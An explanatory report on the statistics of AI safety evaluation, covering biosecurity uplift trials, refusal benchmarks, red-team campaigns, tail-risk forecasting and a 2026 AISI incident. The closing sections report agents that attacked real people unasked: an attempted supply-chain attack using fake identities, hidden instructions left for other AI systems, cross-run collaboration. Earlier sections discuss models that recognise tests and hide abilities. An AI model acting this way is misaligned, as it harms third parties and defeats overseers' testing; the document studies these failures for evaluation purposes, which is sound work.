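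Small trials can also give different results for the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic trial in which people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.1 times as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as without AI, a statistically significant difference. In a later Anthropic trial of similar work, the ratio for the same model was 1.5 and not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues could not find the number of participants in either trial, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between the two results was due to chance.

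*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work. A ratio of 4.16 for correct answers is compatible with one of 0.79 for finished laboratory work, because a novice may receive the right answer and still contaminate the sample.

### The average novice and the most able misuser

An average over novices is of limited use for judging misuse, since one unusually able person may be enough to cause a disaster.

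The trial could easily have missed such people. Suppose 1 novice in 100 has the patience and judgement to succeed with AI but would fail without it. A group of 77 would then have a 46% chance of including none. If the group included one, a single extra success would not visibly change the result.

The confidence interval allows for an increase of up to 6.9 percentage points. If AI caused nobody to fail, up to about 1 in 14 novices could therefore have succeeded only because of it. If AI did cause some novices to fail, the share could be higher, because those failures would cancel out some of the added successes. It is plausible that AI caused some failures, since the models often gave wrong DNA sequences to people who could not recognise the mistake.

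Drug trials have a similar weakness when a medicine injures only a few susceptible patients. But people who misuse AI choose to do so, unlike susceptible patients, and may be more determined than a student paid by the hour, spend more than eight weeks on the work and find someone to help them.

The participants also differed greatly in how much they used AI, whereas researchers in a drug trial set the dose. Some used almost no tokens and others up to 1.4 million. Two left within 48 hours without ever opening the tools, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find out what had gone wrong. The trial therefore measured the effect of *access* to AI, which matters for predicting what happens when a company releases a model to the public. A skilled user trying to elicit a model's capabilities could get a different result.

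Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier AI users did better at cell culture. For each standard step up in usage, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Usage was also not random. A participant whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would make heavy use look less effective than it is.

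The fully equipped laboratory probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, as did not having to obtain materials in secret or join the tasks into one continuous project. Both groups had these advantages, so the effect on their success rates is clearer than the effect on the difference between them. AI might help either more or less with the steps the trial left out.

Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be appropriate for estimating "worst-case frontier risk", or what people could do with better tools built around the models. To estimate the worst case, researchers might instead spend weeks training participants to use AI, select those who are best at it, or give the model to experienced biologists.

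Help for experts may matter more than help for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could have larger consequences. It recommends estimating uplift separately for different kinds of user. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR that the trial covered only one threat, novices doing laboratory work, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are designing something new.

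### When the models change

Rofecoxib stayed the same molecule from the time Merck first sold it until the company withdrew it, so the results of early trials still applied. AI models change quickly. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the laboratory trial. The AI group received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, so the treatment changed during the trial. When the results came out in February 2026, the models it tested were no longer the best available.

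How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why AI made so little difference. A more accurate model could help novices a great deal if they failed because the AI's answers were wrong, but it might not help much if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

There is evidence that the models' wrong answers mattered. Joe Torres, another senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In DNA assembly, the AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but took about as long to request the correct ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also found frequent wrong advice, including on which materials and method to choose. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

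This reanalysis makes the original trial less reassuring about current models. It measures advice, not laboratory work, so it doesn't show that novices would now succeed. A novice with perfect instructions may still fail at a step that takes practice.

A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer than a null result. If models from mid-2025 had clearly enabled novices to do the work, there would be little reason to expect better models to help less, unless developers had added effective safeguards. A null result applies only to the models in the trial and to how people used them at the time, so it is more important to repeat the trial after a null result.

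Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to run fewer repeat trials. Researchers would use past trials to learn how uplift rises with scores on standard tests, predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another human trial only when the prediction is worrying. But models already outperformed most experts on biology tests in 2025, and that did not translate into a clear benefit in the laboratory. There have also been few laboratory trials, and the largest had an interval as wide as 0.24 to 2.62, so any such formula would be mostly guesswork.

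Righetti argues that trials are still worth running because they can correct errors in both tests and expert judgment. The small effect surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also supplied a background rate, which people had disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions.

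The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. He considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

He proposes running trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model released in between. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but only if the model is still under the developer's control. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep using their copies regardless of what later trials show.

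## No harmful output in 520 prompts: what a clean test shows

Laboratory trials with novices are slow and rare. Developers much more often send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. AdvBench, a widely used list, contains 520 requests. If a model refuses all of them, its developer can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones, which matter most when a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

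### What 520 refusals rule out

Kaur calculates how much a test with no harmful output proves. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, but its calculations are short enough to check, and the main ones are correct.

If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is $1-0.05^{1/520}$, or 0.57%, which is about one in 174 prompts. The rule of three approximates this exact formula. If users sent a million similar requests a day, the clean test would still be compatible with about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

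Kaur also asks how often an unsafe model would pass. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.1%, the chance of producing none in 520 prompts is $0.999^{520}$, or 59.4%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
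| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass the test four times in five.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts than ruling out a high rate in one. If an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer could therefore use AdvBench to show that a model's harm rate is probably below 1%, but not to show that a new version has halved that rate.

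### When a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure

Kaur shows that whether a single failure is more informative than many refusals depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a tester is deciding between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. The table gives the factor by which each result of a 520-prompt test changes the odds between them, converted from Kaur's figures in bits.

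| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% v 0.5% | 13.7 in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.5% v 0.25% | 3.7 in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.1% v 0.05% | 1.30 in favour of the lower rate | 1.54 in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.01% v 0.005% | 1.03 in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 in favour of the higher rate |
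| 0.001% v 0.0005% | 1.003 in favour of the lower rate | 1.99 in favour of the higher rate |

In the first two rows, even one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because it is closer to the number expected at that rate. A tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%.

A short calculation shows where the balance changes. Let the higher rate be p, the lower rate p/2 and the number of prompts n. When p is small, n refusals favour the lower rate by a factor of about $e^{np/2}$. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, but the other n − 1 answers are still refusals, so the whole result favours the higher rate by about $2e^{-np/2}$. The two results are equally strong when

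$$e^{np/2}=2e^{-np/2}, \quad\text{or}\quad p=\frac{\ln 2}{n}$$

With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure if the rate is above 0.13%, and weaker if it is below. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, the failure still weakly favours the higher rate. At 0.27% it favours neither rate, and above that it favours the lower one.

The crossing point falls as the test grows. With 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%, so a clean result from a test that large is informative even about quite rare harms.

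For the rarest harms in the table, a failure only doubles the odds because one hypothetical rate is only twice the other. If the alternative is that the model can't produce the harmful output at all, one genuine failure is an existence proof that disproves it. Kaur warns against mixing the two questions. It would be misleading to compare the factor of 20 for a reproduced success with the 1.30 for a clean benchmark and conclude that failures are always far more informative.

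### How many of the 520 prompts count

All these figures assume the 520 prompts are independent trials. Benchmark authors often write a few templates and vary the details, so a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Drug trials have the same problem when their patients come from a few hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results.

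The usual correction is the *design effect*. If the prompts come in families of average size m, and the correlation between answers within a family is ρ, then the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With families of ten prompts and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the denominator is 1.9. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If every prompt in a family always gets the same response, ρ is 1, the benchmark amounts to 52 independent trials, and the upper bound is 5.6%.

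The 1.1% is approximate because the exact formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a statistical model in which each family of prompts has its own failure rate. These corrections all require the developer to publish how the prompts are related, but Kaur found no such information in any of nine public documents on leading models.

Responses to the same prompt form another kind of family. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response would be more useful, since users receive individual responses, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate it.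 For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses went wrong, which shows that responses to the same prompt can be strongly correlated.

### Prompts that resemble real use

Even 520 independent refusals are evidence only about requests like those on the list. Testers have got models to comply with harmful requests by translating the requests or rewording them in the past tense. A model could refuse every AdvBench request as written but fulfil most of them once they were translated or reworded. The 0.57% bound would then be correct for AdvBench but useless for predicting what attackers could obtain.

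Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A list of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation, which weakens this criticism. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

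Testers can make prompts more realistic by imitating real conversations with a model, as OpenAI does in what it calls deployment simulation. However, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method loses precision for rare behaviours. Realistic prompts seldom provoke severe failures, so a test that uses them needs to be very large.

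### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

A test may also find nothing because it can't detect anything. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug does no better than placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have detected an effect.

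For some conditions, such as depression, well-run trials often fail to show that established drugs are better than placebo, partly because many patients on placebo also improve. To interpret such a failure in a trial of a new drug, researchers can include a third group that takes a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats placebo and the new one does not, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats placebo, the trial has shown little about the new drug.

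The known drug is a positive control, like a model with a known dangerous ability in a red-team test. The placebo's counterpart is a model known to lack the ability. Testers need both, because they need to know how often their procedure reports danger in a dangerous model (call this q₁) and how often it does so in an acceptable one (q₀). A clean result then favours the conclusion that a new model is acceptable by a factor of

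$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

If the procedure flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, the factor is 0.9/0.1, or nine. If it flags 85% of acceptable ones instead, the factor is only about 1.06. An attack success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to show that a test is good.

The choice of control also matters. A model without safety training would probably fulfil many of the 520 requests, which would show that the grading program can recognise a harmful answer, but not that the prompts can expose a flaw in a model that refuses almost everything. A model that fails only on a few unusual kinds of request would be a more demanding control.

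ICH E10 is mainly about whether drugs work, but it notes that many of its considerations also apply to safety. One is the incentive to run a trial well. Researchers who hope to show that a drug beats placebo have a strong reason to be careful, because careless work tends to hide the difference. The FDA warns that this incentive can be much weaker when the aim is to show that there is no important difference. A developer hoping for a clean safety test is in the second position, because weak prompts, broken tools and a lenient grader would all make its model look safer.

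### Why a red-team campaign is one trial

Kaur counts a whole red-team campaign as one trial because the prompts in it depend on one another. If an expert wrongly decides early on that role-play is the most promising approach, the next 99 prompts may all fail for that reason.

To get a second trial, a different tester has to start again without seeing what the first one tried. Five such campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 expert campaigns, which is more than most developers would pay for.

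Testers with good controls may not need to run many campaigns. If a campaign detects the dangerous capability in 90% of models that have it and falsely detects it in 10% of models that don't, two clean campaigns lower the odds that a model has it by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. The upper bound on the success rate is still 78% after two campaigns because it uses only those two results. The factor of 81 also uses the testers' earlier results on models whose abilities they already knew. A benchmark of single prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match even one of these campaigns if the rates of harmful output were 0.1% for models with the capability and 0.05% for models without it.

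Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the calculation, and real red teams may be much less discriminating. With rates of 90% and 85%, five clean campaigns change the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one campaign with the better procedure. (Kaur gives the difference in evidence as two orders of magnitude in the caption, but the values in the table, 3.17 and 2.92 bits, are close.) Separate campaigns can also share a weakness. For example, testers who learned their methods from the same papers may all overlook the same attack.

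### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

A positive control doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the new model may hide its abilities even if the control doesn't. Suppose a red team succeeds against the control 90% of the time, but a dangerous new model would recognise half of all campaigns and behave well throughout them. The team would then detect a dangerous new model only 45% of the time. If the team also flags 10% of acceptable models, a clean campaign multiplies the odds that the new model is acceptable by 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6, while the testers believe the factor is 0.9/0.1, or nine.

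More prompts may not help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise AdvBench and refuse everything on it. A dangerous model then passes at least 20% of the time, however long the benchmark is. Even if a safe model always passes, a clean result can raise the odds that the tested model is safe by at most a factor of five. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, that if one decision by the model governs all its answers, the number of answers no longer determines how much testers can learn.

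Testers can reduce this risk by making the test harder to recognise, or by using a control model trained to hide its abilities. The control model would also show how often the procedure catches deliberate underperformance, although the new model might underperform in a different way.

### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

Developers sometimes go beyond reporting a clean result and claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out the statistics such a claim requires.

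The test assumes that the model succeeds at or above some unacceptable rate, p₀, unless the results are good enough to reject that assumption. An ordinary drug trial assumes that two treatments have the same effect, so a trial that is too small tends to make the drug look harmless. Under the reversed test, too few trials cannot rule out the unacceptable rate.

Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1%. A model at that rate would have a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, so 100 failures are not enough to declare the capability absent. The developer needs 299 attempts without a success to bring the chance of wrongly clearing such a model just under 5%. But a much safer model, with a true rate of 0.1%, would pass that test only 74% of the time. If the developer instead plans 473 attempts and allows at most one success, the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the 1% rate is still just under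 5%, and the safer model passes 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators update the evidence after every attempt and stop once it is strong enough. They find it takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. In the example above, with a 5% limit on each kind of error, evaluators could clear the model after 326 attempts without a success. A success along the way would cancel out about 254 of the failed attempts, so they would have to continue. Evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise they could keep checking an ordinary test until it happened to give the answer they wanted.

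The paper also covers developers who test for several capabilities at once. If a model had three dangerous capabilities at exactly the 1% rate, separate tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of wrongly clearing it of at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. With ten capabilities, a clean result would need 528 attempts per capability instead of 299, slightly more than AdvBench's 520.

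In Gupta and colleagues' trial of AI-assisted attack plans, the same correction made it harder to declare a model dangerous. A test of absence starts by assuming that the model is dangerous, so the correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. Anyone more worried about overlooking a dangerous model than about a false alarm should prefer the test of absence.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims of absence were underpowered. The evaluations included too few trials to support those claims at the success rate that the accompanying policy statements implied was acceptable.

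Even an adequately powered test can show only that the success rate is below p₀ under the test's conditions. Calling the capability "absent" is too strong unless the evaluators also have good evidence that their elicitation was close to the best available.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

After a refusal, testers can learn more by asking the same question again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour. If 3 of 10,000 answers to the same query contain dangerous instructions, the elicitation probability is about 0.03%, and a test that samples one answer would almost certainly record a refusal.

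A company that receives a million queries needs to know about the worst query in a million, which a test of a thousand queries probably won't include. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate it by extending the trend among the worst queries in the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and select the ten highest.
2. Convert each of the ten into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as p rises.
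3. Match each score with the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, $\ln(\text{share})=a\psi+b$.
5. To forecast the worst of n future queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

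A simplified example uses only two of the ten points. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. As the share of queries falls tenfold, from 10/1,000 to 1/1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold step. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, which is roughly 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

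The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which has a straight tail on this plot.

The same method can forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which is $1-\prod(1-p_i)$ when each query gets one answer. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up over many queries as they do over repeated attempts.

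### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the value for the worst of 90,000 further ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The errors averaged under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small, but a factor of 3,000 matters when a company handles millions of queries.

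The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the test queries. Forecasts that err high are safer for this purpose, although somewhat biased.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling thousands of answers. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers and 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would work more than half the time. Many of the tails, but not all, were close to a straight line.

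The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. If a company tests a model on questions from its early customers and then sells it to hospitals, the ten highest values may be a poor guide to the hospitals' questions. Attackers are a harder problem because they adapt. Someone who rewrites a request after each refusal may find in 50 attempts a weakness that 90,000 queries from a fixed source would not reveal. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt, and did not give confidence intervals for their forecasts.

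### Sampling the same request 10,000 times

Newer work has made it possible to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took each model's single most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

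| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one of the 313 requests in the ordinary test, but repeated sampling produced a harmful answer to about 56 of them. A user who can press "regenerate" can get some of these answers.

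The second column depends heavily on the accuracy of the automatic grader. If the grader wrongly marked just 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The large differences between models suggest that grading errors can't explain all of the failures, but researchers would need to read the flagged answers to know how many were actually harmful.

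Sampling more than three million answers per model is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's website.

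Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording poorly predicts the probability for another. They get better predictions by measuring many requests and applying extreme value theory to the results, as Jones and colleagues did.

Eshra and colleagues developed a method that works without access to a model's internals. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, and generate variations that produce behaviour at least as severe. Then they repeat the process with a higher threshold. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents the worst one in 1,000 prompts from the original source. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models gave extremely long answers.

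So far, Eshra and colleagues have tested only excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power and are easy to measure. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure for combining words, and the estimates change with the model used to generate them. They therefore present the results as a standard for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in real use.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that their behaviour on a small set of tasks accurately predicts their worst behaviour in a larger deployment. That could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but a predictable model can still be dangerous. The forecast would also be least reliable against an attacker who chose tasks unlike those in the test.

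## Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs: from an incident to a rate

A benchmark such as AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. But in July 2026, while AISI was testing seven models on simulated company networks, AI agents (models that work on their own over many steps, using tools) attacked strangers on the internet without being asked to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that were beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of its 122 runs.

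Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was following instructions when it took over a simulated network, so that test measured capability, while the July incident is evidence about propensity.

### What the agents did

The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

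In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, planting malicious code in software to reach its users. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and made attack software reachable from the public internet, but its set-up did not work.

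AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting harm.

### What the most serious run proves

The attempted supply-chain attack would have been an existence proof even if the other 121 runs had gone as planned. It shows that a model told only to attack a simulated network may also attack real people. AISI didn't need a control group to show this, because nobody else would have sent the maintainer that code.

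It is less certain that the model knew the people it attacked were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the model also appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. The incident therefore proves that Mythos 5 can attack real people unasked, but not that it would do so knowingly.

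The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had connected the agents to the internet and disabled the classifiers. Those choices made the attacks possible but did not direct the agents to attack strangers. AISI had also thought that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, did not clearly need to be forbidden from such behaviour, and one run was enough to show that this was a mistake.

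### Ten runs or nineteen actions

The Hugging Face incident came without a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and published the number for each of the two models involved, so readers can calculate a rate. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, and the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Actions | Runs affected | Share of runs | Exact 95% interval |
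|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 17 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 0 | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 19 | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 15.6%, nearly twice the share of runs affected. That figure is the average number of unsanctioned actions per run, so it would exceed 100% if agents took more than 122 unsanctioned actions. It also depends on how finely AISI divides an agent's behaviour. If an agent creates a fake identity, writes to a maintainer under that name and then edits the message, an investigator could count one action or three. Similarly, doctors could count a TGN1412 volunteer whose lungs and kidneys both failed as one injured patient or as two injuries.

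Treating the actions as independent also exaggerates the evidence for a difference between the models. Of the 78 runs with Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 35 used Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such actions and every action were independent, each action would have a 35/78 chance of coming from Sol. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 17 for Mythos 5 and 2 for Sol would then be about 0.002. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 Sol runs, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 0.02. Counting actions instead of runs makes the p-value ten times smaller, mostly because one agent acted repeatedly.

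Even the runs were not fully independent. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had exposed. Unsanctioned actions in different runs could therefore share a source, somewhat as ten infections on a hospital ward may come from only a few sources.

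According to iTnews, four Mythos 5 runs independently exposed attack tools to the public internet. If those were the only independent cases for Mythos 5, its rate would be 9.3% (interval 2.6% to 22.1%), and comparing it with Sol's single run would give p = 0.37. That count is probably too strict, but it shows how much the apparent difference between the models depends on the links between runs.

The definition of an event matters as much as the trial unit. A week before the July incident, AISI published rates of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs. That is over four times its 2.9% rate in the incident, but AISI counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action as cheating, even if it never touched a real person's property. The interval for the 2.9% also extends to 14.9%, so the two rates would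 be compatible even if they measured the same thing.

### Why 8% is not the rate in ordinary use

Few people use a model the way AISI did in July, with a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope, which may have encouraged them to go outside it. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the information they needed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

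The evaluation also attracted attention because something had gone wrong in it. Researchers who calculate the cancer rate only in the one town out of 50 with a striking cluster of cases will usually overestimate the rate in similar towns. For the same reason, 8.2% is probably too high for similar cybersecurity tests, most of which never became news. According to iTnews, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, which should eventually give a fairer denominator.

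A larger denominator can make a rate look too low. After separate incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic used a model to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is less than one incident per two million transcripts, but a model answering a question about a web page has little opportunity to attack anyone. To estimate propensity, researchers need to count only the runs in which the model could have misbehaved and had some reason to.

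### Replaying the incident

An incident rarely shows what caused it, because many conditions are present at once. Testers can find the cause by restoring the situation and changing one condition at a time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, did this for the attempted supply-chain attack. They summarised the original transcript up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They then edited the summary and let the model continue from there, with another program simulating the internet and the people on it.

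The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With a section also added telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, exact interval 2.5% to 31.2%).

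The replays were much better controlled than the incident itself. The original run left open whether Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked evidence that its target was real. In the replays, more evidence changed its answers but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. The replays resemble drug rechallenge, in which a patient takes a suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but they put no maintainer at risk.

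Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% is consistent with the 20.9% for Mythos 5 in the original evaluation because it covers only runs that had already reached that point. Similarly, the risk of death is far higher among patients in intensive care than among everyone who caught the disease.

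### From the incident to a designed test of GPT-6 Astra

Replaying one transcript repeatedly tests only a single case, so AISI built a new test with many cases to learn whether the behaviour occurs more widely, and applied it to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. In each scenario the model had to solve a hard hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every website, network and person.

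GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the most serious stage, in 29% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6%. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

Drug regulators take a similar step when they follow up a *signal*, a suspicion based on a few case reports. A reliable rate of narcolepsy after Pandemrix vaccination in Finland could come from a study of the vaccinated population, but not from a single case report. The follow-up needs new data because the cases that led to the suspicion will tend to support it. AISI likewise collected new runs instead of testing its idea on the 122 old runs that had prompted it.

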